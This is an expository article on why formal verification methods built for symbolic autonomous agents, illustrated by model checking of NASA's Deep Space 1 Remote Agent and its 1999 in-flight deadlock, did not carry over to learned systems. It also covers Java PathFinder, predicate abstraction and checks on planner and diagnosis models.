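# Why verification methods for symbolic autonomous agents did not carry over to learned systems

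## What a symbolic agent is and how its software can be checked

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to establish whether a system meets a precise requirement. From the mid-1990s, researchers in space and robotics applied it to autonomous agents, which are programs that choose for themselves what to do and when. Most agents of that period were symbolic, meaning that they chose their actions by running explicit rules, models and search procedures that people had written. Many later agents are learned systems, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that a training procedure has fitted to data or reward. The older verification methods did not carry over directly to learned systems, partly because of how symbolic agents were built and what it meant to check one.

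These agents were usually built in layers. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes the common form, with hardware at the bottom, continuous control such as an aircraft's autopilot above it, and at the top a component that makes large, infrequent choices, such as picking a new destination after a fault. On a spacecraft, the top layer had three parts. A planner turned goals into a timed set of activities. An executive carried out the plan by issuing commands and reacting to their results. A diagnosis engine used a model of the hardware to infer its state from those commands and the sensor readings. Beneath this layer, conventional flight software still did the fast numerical work, such as holding the spacecraft's orientation. The Remote Agent, which NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, had this form.

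### From a goal to a command

On Deep Space 1, the ground team could set a goal even less specific than photographing an asteroid. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) quotes one that specified only an hour of orbit determination every day. The planner used its model to work out that this required photographing asteroids, and got the choice of asteroids from the navigation software.

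The planner starts with an incomplete plan containing the spacecraft's present state and its goals, and adds activities until the plan satisfies every constraint in its model. When it reaches a dead end, it backs up and tries a different choice. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) prints the model's full entry for taking an image. The camera must be idle immediately before and after, and taking the image uses 140 units of power. Throughout the exposure, the spacecraft must hold a constant orientation and the camera must be healthy and in its ready mode. If the spacecraft is pointing somewhere else, the planner inserts a turn and gets its duration from the attitude-control software. The finished plan is a set of parallel timelines, one for each independent part of the spacecraft, with some slack in the start and end times. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes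 on the flight computer.

The executive runs one thread (a separately scheduled strand of a program) for each timeline. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe how these threads coordinate to take a picture in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. When the turn ends, the orientation thread moves on to "keep pointing at target", and only then can the camera thread start "take picture". The executive breaks that task into single snapshots, sends the commands one at a time to the flight software, and checks throughout that the camera stays on.

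Meanwhile, the diagnosis engine receives a copy of every command. When the executive switches the camera on, the engine predicts what the switch sensor and the current sensor should show. If the readings differ from the prediction, it searches for the most likely combination of working and broken components that would explain them. For example, the switch may have stuck or the sensor may have failed. The engine then proposes the simplest repair, which may just be sending the command again. If no repair works, the executive drops the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that doesn't use the camera.

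People wrote all of this knowledge and can read it. Much of it consists of flight rules, which are written constraints on what a spacecraft may be commanded to do. One rule in the Deep Space 1 model forbids taking pictures while the engine is thrusting. Bernard and colleagues note that in older practice, flight rules were used at best to check a command sequence that somebody had already written. The planner instead used them to generate the sequence.

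### Why testing was not enough

That change removed a safeguard. On a conventional mission, according to Pell and colleagues, a ground team turns the mission plan into a time-ordered list of dozens or hundreds of commands, often runs the list on a simulator, revises it if the predicted behaviour looks wrong, and then transmits it. With an agent on board, nobody has written or reviewed the sequence the spacecraft executes. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) lists the technology's ability to "synthesize new untested sequences" when something unexpected happens as a perceived risk.

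The program that composes the sequences can be tested, but the number of possible cases makes this difficult. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, put the planner's possible inputs and outputs in the billions. They described the inputs with 20 parameters, picked a few values for each, and built a test set in which every permissible pair of values occurred together at least once. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks, largely because people had to interpret the results and update the tests as the model changed. The team found one bug by luck. It depended on the particular values of three continuous quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time to the next navigation window and the length of a turn. The testers had chosen their values by intuition and knew of no way to measure how much of the planner's behaviour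 the cases covered. More realistic testing was even slower. Bernard and colleagues report that the team managed ten tests in four weeks on one high-fidelity testbed.

More test cases would not have solved everything, either. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, points out that when several parts of a controller run at once, the same inputs can lead to different orders of execution. A test that passed may therefore fail on the next run when only the timing has changed. Agents are also harder to test in practice. Testers can attach their equipment to the channel through which human operators command a conventional controller, whereas an agent closes the control loop on board.

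Bernard and colleagues were less worried. They thought the agent's behaviour was not qualitatively different from that of ordinary fault protection, which also commands a spacecraft without waiting for an operator, and that testing could build confidence in both. They have a point that the two carry a similar kind of risk, but engineers usually work out a fault-protection response in advance and can test it, while a planner produces its output only when it runs.

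### Specifications

Any stronger check needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Most specifications combine safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a spacecraft's camera taking a picture during thrust. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the spacecraft taking a picture that ground controllers requested.

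English is too loose for a machine to check, so researchers write such properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, list its basic operators, of which two matter most here. The box □ means "always", in every state from now on. The diamond ◇ means "eventually", in some state now or later. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the two requirements become:

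- □ ¬(thrusting ∧ imaging)
- □ (requested → ◇ taken)

A recording of a single moment with the engine and the camera both active is enough to refute the safety property. No finite recording can refute the liveness property, because the picture might still be taken later. A violation is a run that continues forever without the picture, which in a finite system means a loop. If the property includes a deadline, however, a finite recording can refute it. In Pecheur's example, a program must release a lock within 30 milliseconds, and a clock can show that it has missed the deadline.

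A program may also satisfy a specification that is wrong. Smith and colleagues had spacecraft engineers review the English versions of their rules for accuracy and gaps before checking plans against the formal logic versions.

### Model checking on a toy system

Model checking automatically searches all of a system's reachable states for violations of a specification. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s to analyse communication protocols. The input describes what a state consists of, where the system starts and which steps can lead from one state to another.

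Take two tasks, A and B, that share one camera. A lock, a variable with the value "free" or "taken", is supposed to keep them from using the camera at the same time. Each task repeats three steps:

1. Read the lock, and go on only if it is free.
2. Set the lock to "taken" and start using the camera.
3. Stop using the camera and set the lock to "free".

At any moment, a task is idle, cleared (it has read "free" but has not yet set the lock) or using the camera. The computer may switch between the tasks after any step. The specification is □ ¬(A using ∧ B using).

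The model checker begins in the start state, tries every possible step, records each new state and repeats the procedure from there.

| State | Task A | Task B | Lock | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | idle | idle | free | 2, 3 |
| 2 | cleared | idle | free | 4, 5 |
| 3 | idle | cleared | free | 5, 6 |
| 4 | using | idle | taken | 1 |
| 5 | cleared | cleared | free | 7, 8 |
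| 6 | idle | using | taken | 1 |
| 7 | using | cleared | taken | 3, 9 |
| 8 | cleared | using | taken | 2, 9 |
| 9 | using | using | taken | violation |

The model checker reports the route to state 9, the bad state, as a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates the specification. In this run, A reads "free", B reads "free", A sets the lock and starts, and then B sets the lock and starts. The fault lies in the gap between reading the lock and setting it. A tester would see the fault only if the computer happened to switch tasks during that gap, which may be a few instructions long.

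If the programmer closes the gap by making reading and setting the lock one indivisible step, only three states remain reachable: both tasks idle, A using, and B using. None of them violates the specification, so the search proves that the model meets it. The repaired system still fails the liveness property ◇(A using), because the computer could let B take and release the lock forever while A waits. The counterexample is a loop between "both idle" and "B using". A scheduler that alternated strictly between the tasks would remove it.

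### State explosion and abstraction

The search in the table stopped at the first violation; a full search would have reached 13 states. For *n* tasks of the same faulty kind with one lock, the total is 2·3ⁿ − 2ⁿ − 1, which gives 45 states for three tasks, 117,073 for ten and roughly seven billion for twenty. Each new task about triples the count, a problem known as state explosion. Soon after the Deep Space 1 flight, Pecheur wrote that model checkers of the time could handle several million states, a limit that the toy system passes at around fourteen tasks.

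Real systems have far more states. In the lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) compares a circuit with 1,024 states, which a modern model checker handles easily, with the smallest cache memory of one core in an ordinary Intel processor, which has about 2 to the power of 512,000 states. Researchers have found ways to check larger systems. Symbolic model checking, for example, can handle much larger ones because it stores sets of states as logical conditions instead of listing each state, but in the worst case the conditions grow exponentially too.

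The essential remedy is abstraction, in which engineers replace the system with a smaller model that leaves out detail so that the search can finish. The toy system is already an abstraction. It omits exposure times, image files and camera temperature because none of these affects whether two tasks hold the lock at the same time. If a model omits something that the property depends on, the search can miss a real error. If it is too coarse in other ways, it can allow runs that the real program could never produce, and a counterexample based on such a run is a false alarm. Menzies and Pecheur observe that analysts usually rewrite a model several times before it is both small enough and accurate enough. In Pecheur's experience, this work took most of the time, rather than the search, and required a deep understanding of both the program and the model checker. Where no workable model exists,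 engineers can still check a program while it runs, using either a monitor that compares its events with a specification or a safety kernel that blocks unsafe commands.

Symbolic agents were easier to model because much of the abstraction was already part of their design. Fisher and colleagues note that the decision-making layer rarely depends on a sensor's exact value. It receives an on-or-off alert that a reading has crossed a threshold. The diagnosis engine on Deep Space 1 worked from similarly coarse descriptions. In this style of model, a valve has four main conditions (open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed) and no figures for pressure or flow. Menzies and Pecheur concluded that such models needed only minor adaptation before a model checker could search them.

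### Learned systems

A learned system, by contrast, gets its behaviour from training. Its core is usually a neural network, a large arithmetic formula made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. In one form of training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and repeatedly shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. In another, reinforcement learning, the network controls something, often in a simulator, and the program shifts the weights to raise a numerical score, the reward. In an agent, the trained network serves as a policy, the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For instance, it might take in camera pixels and speed and output a steering angle. People choose the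 structure of the network, the training data and the reward, but nobody writes a rule inside it such as "no pictures while thrusting". Training usually ends before the system enters service, although some systems keep adapting in operation.

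## Model checking the plan executive: the Remote Agent and its deadlock in flight

In April and May 1997, two years before the Remote Agent flew, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried model checking on the agent's executive. The executive suited the method because it ran many concurrent tasks that shared data and waited for one another. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe this study in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, along with a second one they carried out over a weekend after the executive stopped working in space.

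### The 1997 study

The executive had three layers. The bottom layer provided core services and worked like a small operating system, running tasks side by side and keeping them from interfering with one another. The middle layer held more general modules, including the one that stepped through a plan, and the top layer held the programs for Deep Space 1's particular jobs. The study covered part of the bottom layer, mainly how tasks reserved what they needed.

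A task often needed some condition, such as the camera being on, to hold for as long as it ran. Another task might need the camera off. To prevent such conflicts, each task had to lock a condition in a shared table before bringing it about. The software also kept a database of the conditions that currently held. A background task, the daemon, slept until the table or the database changed, then compared the two. If a locked condition no longer held, perhaps because the camera had switched itself off, the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that depended on that condition.

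The researchers used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. SPIN cannot read Lisp, the language of the executive, so they translated about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand into 500 lines of Promela, SPIN's modelling language. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details and limited the number of tasks and conditions so that the search would finish. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one more week. They simplified by judgement and did not prove that every error in the Lisp would also appear in the model, so they may have missed some. But every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp.

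Only after building the model did they settle on two properties to check. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. To check it, they put an assertion at the end of each task, a statement that SPIN reports if it is ever false. The second was that if a locked condition breaks, every task relying on it eventually stops, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. This is a liveness property:

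- □ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

To check such a formula, SPIN builds a small state machine that accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate it. Here, those are the runs in which a condition breaks and the tasks are never notified. SPIN then steps this machine and the model forward together and searches for a run that both allow. If no such run exists, the model satisfies the formula. When two tasks take steps that do not affect each other, both orders lead to the same state, so SPIN saves work by following only one of them. Depending on the version of the model, SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, which took between half a second and 20 seconds and at most 7 megabytes of memory.

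The study found five errors. One violated the first property. When a locked condition failed, the daemon could interrupt the task just as it was about to release the lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would release its locks, but they had not protected the release step itself from interruption. Three more errors violated the second property, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The four serious errors all arose when tasks took turns in an unexpected order. According to the executive's programmers, testing and review would probably not have found them. The study also exposed a major design flaw.

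### How a task can miss an event

One of the errors concerned how the daemon went to sleep. Tasks in the executive notified one another by signaling events. A signal woke any task waiting for that event but had no immediate effect on a busy task. To keep busy tasks from missing signals, each event had a counter that went up by one with every signal. Before going to sleep, a task compared the counter with the value it had last stored. If the two differed, a signal had arrived in the meantime, and the task ran its loop again instead of sleeping.

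This precaution left a gap between the comparison and the sleep. In SPIN's counterexample, the daemon checks the lock table, finds no problem, then compares the counters and finds no change. A condition then breaks and its signal raises the counter, but the daemon has already made its comparison and goes to sleep. Unless a later event wakes it, the affected tasks keep relying on a condition that no longer holds.

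The mistake is the same as in the toy camera lock. Programmers call it a race condition because the outcome depends on which task acts first.

The gap can stop two tasks when each depends on the other's signals. In the code that later failed in flight, one task waited for event 1 and then signalled event 2, while the other waited for event 2 and then signalled event 1. Suppose event 1's counter is at 4 and the first task has stored that value.

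| Step | What happens | Event 1 counter | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first task compares the counter with its stored value and finds no change | 4 | about to sleep | working |
| 2 | The computer switches to the second task, which signals event 1 | 5 | about to sleep | working |
| 3 | The second task finds no new event 2 and goes to sleep until one arrives | 5 | about to sleep | asleep |
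| 4 | The first task resumes where it left off and goes to sleep until the next event 1 | 5 | asleep | asleep |

Only the second task can send event 1 and only the first can send event 2, so the tasks are deadlocked and neither will ever wake. The first task still has 4 stored while the counter shows 5, so a second comparison would have revealed the missed signal, but the task can't make one while it sleeps. The task missed the signal because it came after the first comparison but before the task went to sleep.

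In 1997, the researchers proposed putting the daemon's comparison and its sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer may not switch to another task. A signal can then arrive only before the comparison or after the daemon is asleep, and the daemon handles both cases correctly. Falling asleep has to end the critical section, since otherwise no other task could run and send the signal.

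### The flight of May 1999

The Remote Agent team had planned a 12-hour run to build confidence, followed by six days of full control. Changes to the mission reduced the six days to two. Then, on 6 May, Deep Space 1 developed an unrelated fault that took a week to clear, and the team skipped the 12-hour run. The two-day run began at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operated the mission, reported in its press release *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* that the spacecraft was then nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth.

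The run went well for most of a day. The planner produced a plan, the executive carried it out, and the agent coped with a simulated stuck camera switch. The agent turned the spacecraft towards asteroids, photographed them and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, controllers noticed that it had not commanded the engine to stop when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of the agent was still running. The spacecraft was in no danger, and controllers could switch off the whole agent with a single command. They first used the executive's ability to accept low-level commands to collect information about its state, then halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., as SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reported. By then, the agent had met about 70% of its test objectives.

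By late that afternoon, the team had found the cause. The plan-execution code lacked a critical section, and two threads were each blocked waiting for the other.

Before the flight, the error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's testbed, according to Havelund and colleagues. Nayak and colleagues report that the two threads had raced thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one race in a thousand ended in deadlock, 3,000 races would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. The true rate also depends on timing, which changes with the operating system, the other programs running and other differences between a testbed and a spacecraft.

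The testers had found many other bugs, but accounts differ on how many. Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 over 18 months of tests on the simpler testbeds, while Nayak and colleagues give more than 800 in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, of which 100 concerned the executive, but these included requests for changes and a few reminders. Some of the gap may come from record-keeping, since Nayak and colleagues say developers often fixed bugs without filing a report.

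The team wrote a patch at once. Overnight, in about ten hours, it also designed a new six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives and tested it together with the patch. Project managers accepted the new run but refused the patch because it had not had enough testing. They had also been cautious about late changes before the flight, since every fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of tests. A review board had rejected six of the last ten changes that developers requested. The managers also judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it recurred. The agent therefore flew on Friday 21 May with the flaw still in place. The deadlock did not recur, and the agent met the rest of its objectives.

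The team diagnosed the deadlock remotely, using data that controllers requested from the spacecraft, but did not send the fix to the spacecraft. Popular accounts often differ on this point. *Very Remote Debugging*, for instance, describes the team diagnosing and fixing the running code from 100 million miles away.

### Two other surprises

Besides the deadlock, the planner also behaved differently in flight than in rehearsal. Shortly after the start on Monday, engineers watched a graph of the planner's progress through its plan against the number of options it had tried. In a ground test the day before, under what they believed were the same conditions, the line had risen almost straight. In flight, the planner repeatedly backed up and tried again, though it still produced a correct plan. The engineers later traced the difference to a file of target asteroids that did not match the copy on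 the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

Bernard and colleagues took this as evidence that the planner could handle last-minute changes. They also admitted that their own unease at the time resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous spacecraft. Model checking the executive could not have prevented this surprise, because the planner was a separate component, the plan violated no specification, and the discrepancy lay in a data file. Comparing the two copies of the file would have revealed the discrepancy.

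The other surprise came on Friday, when a status value was lost between the flight software and the agent as the agent was starting the ion engine. Without confirmation that the engine had changed state, the agent correctly stopped sending start-up commands, but its record of the engine's state no longer matched the real engine. The mismatch was harmless. Nine months later, Bernard and colleagues still did not know why the value was lost.

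A broader model might have helped somewhat here. Promela can represent a channel that loses messages, and a search of the executive together with such a channel could have produced a run in which the agent's record differed from the engine's real state. But the team already knew that lost messages could cause this, and had decided that the obvious remedy, resending status values at intervals, was beyond the scope of the experiment. A counterexample would have confirmed a known weakness. A model of the executive alone could not have explained why the value disappeared, because the loss happened outside the executive.

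### The weekend exercise

The Ames researchers heard about the failure on Tuesday and offered to help. On Friday morning, the flight team, which had known the answer since Tuesday, gave them the executive's source code without pointing out the error and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The Ames group knew only that the failure involved "handshaking" between a planner process and an executive process. To avoid picking up further hints, they resolved to finish before the flight team returned on Monday, and they called the exercise a "clean room" experiment.

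They split into two groups. On Friday afternoon, the first group read through the code and extracted roughly 700 suspicious lines, without being certain that they contained the error. On Saturday afternoon, it gave these lines to the second group and explained how they worked, but did not say which part it suspected. The second group spent most of its time understanding the code, then wrote a small model of it in Java. It searched the model with Java PathFinder, a program that the Ames researchers had written after the 1997 study to translate Java into Promela for SPIN. On Sunday morning, Java PathFinder found a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

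The search was less blind than the rules suggest. Members of both groups noticed that the suspicious lines resembled the daemon's faulty code from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues say that the resemblance "contributed greatly" to narrowing the search. The researchers found the right few lines by reading the code and recalling the earlier bug, then used the model checker to demonstrate the error they suspected. Because they focused on so little code, reducing it to a small Java program took about two hours, whereas the broad model of 1997 had taken 12 person-weeks. The flight team, which had data from the stuck spacecraft, had found the error within a day without a model checker.

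### Would verification have prevented the failure?

SPIN's finding was public, which can make it seem that the tool had found the in-flight bug two years earlier and that NASA flew it anyway. A newsletter for SPIN users, preserved on Netlib, summarised the technical report of April 1998 and mentioned a major design flaw that was still unresolved. The researchers presented the study in Paris in November 1998, according to the programme in Netlib's *SPIN98 Workshop* (1998).

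The abstract of *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund et al., 2001) calls the bug that struck in flight identical to one SPIN had found in the 1997 study, but places it in another part of the system. Havelund and colleagues add that programmers wrote that part after the study ended, so checking the whole executive in 1997 would not have caught the error. The group was neither assigned nor staffed to do so anyway, since its purpose was to evaluate the technology. NASA cleared the Remote Agent for flight mainly through conventional testing.

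A later check might well have caught the deadlock, since the weekend exercise showed that SPIN finds it easily once somebody has modelled the right lines. But someone would have had to choose those lines in advance, from a program that was still changing, or repeat weeks of modelling for each new version. Programmers could also have taken simpler precautions. Once they knew about the daemon's error, they could have searched the code for every place where a task compares a counter and then sleeps. They could also have provided one indivisible operation, "sleep unless something has changed", and banned the two-step version.

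Ron Garret designed the language programmers used to write the executive's tasks. In an interview for CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*, he says that the language's structure ruled out race conditions and deadlocks, and that a formal proof had confirmed this. But a colleague who could not get the behaviour he needed from the approved constructs called a lower-level Lisp function, which the proof did not cover. Garret blames himself for not making it clear that programmers should use only the approved constructs.

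Part of Garret's account is hard to reconcile with the published record. If he means the 1997 study, it found five errors in the implementation of that language. Its model covered only two properties and a limited number of tasks, so even a clean result after repairs would not have proved that no program in the language could deadlock. Garret also recalls that the team freed the stuck run and let it continue, whereas the reports from 1999 and 2000 describe a halted run and a new one three days later. Still, his explanation of how the fault got in is plausible, because a proof about a language applies only to programs that keep to the language.

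Bernard and colleagues had aimed their tests at the models of the spacecraft and expected those tests to cover the general machinery too, such as the executive's method of running a plan. That was reasonable for old code that had already run with many different models, but new code had no such history. They therefore recommended formal methods for the general machinery in particular, since it stays the same from one mission to the next and several missions can share the cost.

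### Java PathFinder and predicate abstraction

Whether anyone would follow that advice depended largely on how much work modelling took. The Ames researchers had drawn the same conclusion in 1997 and divided the problem in two. One part was translating programs into Promela, which Java PathFinder automated. They chose Java because it was a modern language with threads built in, while Lisp's future at NASA was doubtful. The translator took eight months to write. The group tried it on a 1,500-line game server, a file-transfer protocol for satellites and a data-transmission protocol for the space shuttle's ground control. It had few users at first, and an early catalogue entry lists one site and six people.

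The other part was abstraction, which the event counter made necessary. The counter grows with every signal, so a program that runs forever keeps entering new states and the search cannot finish. Over the weekend, the researchers made the model finite by having the counter run 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0, but they had not proved that this change was harmless. For example, if three signals arrive while a task is busy, the shortened counter returns to its old value and the task detects no change, whereas the real counter would have increased by three. A counterexample that depended on this difference would be a false alarm.

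Predicate abstraction offers a more reliable solution. It replaces numbers with the true-or-false facts that matter to the program. The tasks never use the counter's actual value, only whether it equals the value they have stored. The abstract program can therefore drop both numbers and keep a single fact, "equal", for each pair of task and event. Each statement in the original program then becomes a statement about that fact:

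- When a task stores the counter's current value, "equal" becomes true.
- When a signal raises the counter and "equal" was true, it becomes false.
- When a signal raises the counter and "equal" was already false, the result is uncertain, because adding one might have made the numbers match. The abstract program allows both answers, and the model checker tries each.
- When a task makes its comparison, it goes to sleep if "equal" is true.

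Tracking a second fact, that the counter is never less than the stored value, removes the uncertainty in the third case, because adding one to the counter only takes it further ahead. The deadlock still occurs, because the first task finds "equal" true, a signal then makes it false, and the task goes to sleep anyway.

The Ames group built a tool that abstracted Java programs in this way. A user named the variables to remove and the facts to keep, and the tool worked out how each statement affected those facts, using a program that checks logical formulas automatically. The method was sound, meaning that the abstract program allowed every run that the original did, so if the model checker found no assertion violation in the abstract program, the original had none either. A poor choice of facts left the abstract program too vague to settle whether the original could violate an assertion. The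 group applied the tool successfully to its Java version of the flight error, which largely automated the abstraction that people had improvised over the weekend, except for the choice of facts.

Many researchers at the time preferred to check designs, which are smaller than programs and exist earlier. *Model Checking Programs*, a later paper on Java PathFinder, uses the Remote Agent to argue for checking the code as well. Programmers often introduce deadlocks or omit critical sections at a level of detail that a design does not contain. For example, a designer would probably describe comparing a counter and going to sleep as one step, "wait for the next event", which would hide the gap between them. The Ames researchers later rebuilt Java PathFinder so that it no longer needed SPIN. The new version was a special Java virtual machine (the software that runs compiled Java programs) that could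 return to an earlier point in a run and try a different order of steps. NASA released it as open-source software in 2005.

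## Checking the models that planners and diagnosis engines use

The Remote Agent's executive was an ordinary concurrent program, and its errors lay in the code. The planner and the diagnosis engine, by contrast, each combined a general search program with a declarative model, which describes what the parts of one particular spacecraft can do but gives no sequence of steps to run. Engineers can reuse the search program and write a new model for each mission. A newer version of Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis engine, flew on the Earth Observing-1 satellite in 2004. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues explain in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that moving Livingstone to a new vehicle requires only a new model. They kept the engine and the model strictly separate, partly because sending new code to the satellite took more than a week.

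Errors are more likely to be in the model than in the search engine, because the engine is reused while the model is new each time. Pecheur compares the engine to a C compiler, which programmers trust without checking it themselves. The engine rests on a few well-documented algorithms, and its makers can verify it once for everyone. But if the model is wrong, even an engine that reasons correctly will reach wrong conclusions. For instance, if a model omits the possibility of a valve sticking, the engine can never diagnose a stuck valve.

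### Translating diagnosis models for SMV

A Livingstone model describes each component by its modes. On Earth Observing-1, the electronics of the Hyperion camera had three working modes (idle, standby and imaging) and two fault modes. The model lists what must be true in each mode, what triggers a change of mode, and roughly how likely each fault is. It also connects the components. For example, when the electronics are on, the camera produces an image of the Earth if its cover is open and a dark image if the cover is closed.

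*From Livingstone to SMV* describes a program that translates Livingstone models into the input language of SMV, a symbolic model checker from Carnegie Mellon University. Pecheur and Simmons wrote it to spare developers the slow hand modelling that the executive had needed. In both languages, all components take their steps at the same time. The main difficulty was that the languages had different rules for naming variables.

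The developer writes the property to check in Livingstone's own notation. In Pecheur's example, the temperature must be high whenever a heater is on. The translator turns this into:

- AG ((h1.mode = on) → (t1.temp = high))

AG means "in every state of every possible run". A counterexample might be a run in which the heater has just come on, and the developer would have to decide whether to correct the model or the property. In later slides, Pecheur (2006) describes a translator that also converts counterexamples back into Livingstone's terms, so the developer doesn't need to learn SMV.

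The translator can also generate some checks itself. Each mode has a list of conditions and the mode that follows from each, and exactly one condition should hold at each step. Suppose a closed valve opens when it receives the command "open" and stays closed when the power is off. If the command arrives while the power is off, both conditions hold, and the model requires the valve to be open and closed at once. Such conflicts are easy to miss because each line looks reasonable alone. On request, the translator writes a property for every mode stating that no two of its conditions can hold together.

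Developers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, yet SMV processed it in less than a minute. It suited symbolic model checking because every state lay within three steps of the start. The developers could check, for example, whether the plant could reach normal operation and recover from failures. Pecheur does not report any particular error in the plant's model, so the case is better evidence of the method's speed and ease of use than of its ability to find bugs.

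Even with a correct model, the engine can miss a fault. In a ground test for Earth Observing-1, the software switched a camera's data gate on and then off again before the reading that should have confirmed "on" arrived. Livingstone treats everything as working until a reading contradicts this. It received only the final "off", which matched its prediction, so it missed the simulated fault. SMV could not have revealed this, because the translation includes neither the engine nor delays in the data.

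Pecheur therefore proposed running the real engine against a simulator, with a test program that systematically tries different faults and orders of events, returning to each choice to try the alternatives. Lindsey and Pecheur took this approach in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*. It avoids translation errors, but real code runs much more slowly than an abstract model, so testers have to limit the search to a few typical missions.

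### Is this plan valid?

Three questions about a planner are easy to confuse but need different kinds of checks: whether a particular plan is valid, whether the model permits any unsafe plan, and whether the planner will find a plan in time.

A single plan is the easiest thing to check. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to a state satisfying the goal. The plan meets a safety property if every state along the way does. A program can check that the plan reaches the goal and meets the safety property by going through it one action at a time.

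For example, a spacecraft might start with its engine on and 100 units of charge in its battery. Its goal is to store a picture of an asteroid, and the charge must never fall below 20.

| Action | What it requires | What it changes | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine | engine on | engine off | 95 |
| Turn to the asteroid | engine off | camera faces asteroid | 65 |
| Take the picture | engine off, camera faces asteroid | picture stored | 25 |

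The plan is valid and safe because each action's requirements hold when it starts, the last state contains the picture, and the charge never falls below 25. If the first two actions were swapped, the check would fail immediately, because the spacecraft would be turning with its engine on.

Such a check is useful even if the planner has bugs, since it does not depend on how the planner found the plan. The Remote Agent team automatically checked the plans from its planner tests against formal rules. Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, describe a similar check for use in orbit, a "telecommand verifier" that determines whether a sequence of instructions is safe before the satellite executes it. But a checker that uses the same model as the planner will miss errors in that model. If the turn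 in the example really used 50 units, the checker would still approve the plan, and the battery would end at 5.

### Does the model permit an unsafe plan?

Suppose the spacecraft starts with 90 units instead. The same three actions still meet all their requirements and reach the goal, but the charge ends at 15. The model permits this because none of its actions requires a minimum charge. Finding such gaps means searching all the plans the model allows, which is a task for a model checker.

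Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center translated a small planner model of an autonomous robot by hand for three model checkers, SMV, SPIN and Murphi, and found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds and the other two took about 30 seconds. A planner's model rules out relatively little, so many different states can follow any given one. SPIN and Murphi had to visit each of these states, while SMV could represent them together in fairly compact formulas.

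These translations ignored time, which is central to a planner's constraints. Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund therefore translated planner constraints into timed automata, the input of the model checker UPPAAL. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and steps, with clocks added. All the clocks run at the same rate, and a step can reset a clock or depend on its reading. Suppose a turn takes between 10 and 20 minutes. A clock starts from zero when the automaton enters the state "turning". The automaton may leave that state once the clock reads 10 and must leave by the time it reads 20. A second automaton, for the camera, can share the step that ends the turn, so that imaging cannot begin before then. UPPAAL can then search for a run that reaches a bad combination of states, such as an open camera cover during thrust. Because a clock can show infinitely many values, UPPAAL groups them into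 ranges that it can treat alike. Pecheur described the Ames work with UPPAAL as experiments still in progress, and thought that real-time model checkers did not yet scale to models of realistic size.

A model checker can also report action sequences that no planner would return. Shrinah and Eder give the example of a diver who photographs places in an underwater cave. Each swim or photograph uses one tank of air. The safety property is that the diver never ends up away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. When they gave SPIN only this property, it found a violation in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water, swims to the next location and cannot get back. A planner would not return this sequence because its goal is to have a photograph and the diver back at the surface, and the sequence achieves neither.

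False alarms like this can do harm. An engineer who adds restrictions to remove them may block useful plans or introduce a real error. Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to search only for runs that both violate the safety property, *p*, and reach the goal, *g*. They also block every step after the goal, because the planner would stop there. The model checker then tests this formula:

- ¬(◇¬p ∧ ◇g)

With this change, SPIN searched the whole diving model and found no counterexample. The result applies only to one start state, one goal, and planners that never add unnecessary actions. For a spacecraft that receives new goals every day, engineers would have to repeat the check for each goal.

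### Will the planner find a plan in time?

A safe model may still be too hard for a planner to use within its time limit. According to Nayak and colleagues, the Remote Agent team's tests with paired input values produced most of the 211 problem reports on the planner in 1998. In early 1999, problems that the formal tests had not revealed led to another 22 change requests. In the vast majority of these cases, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time.

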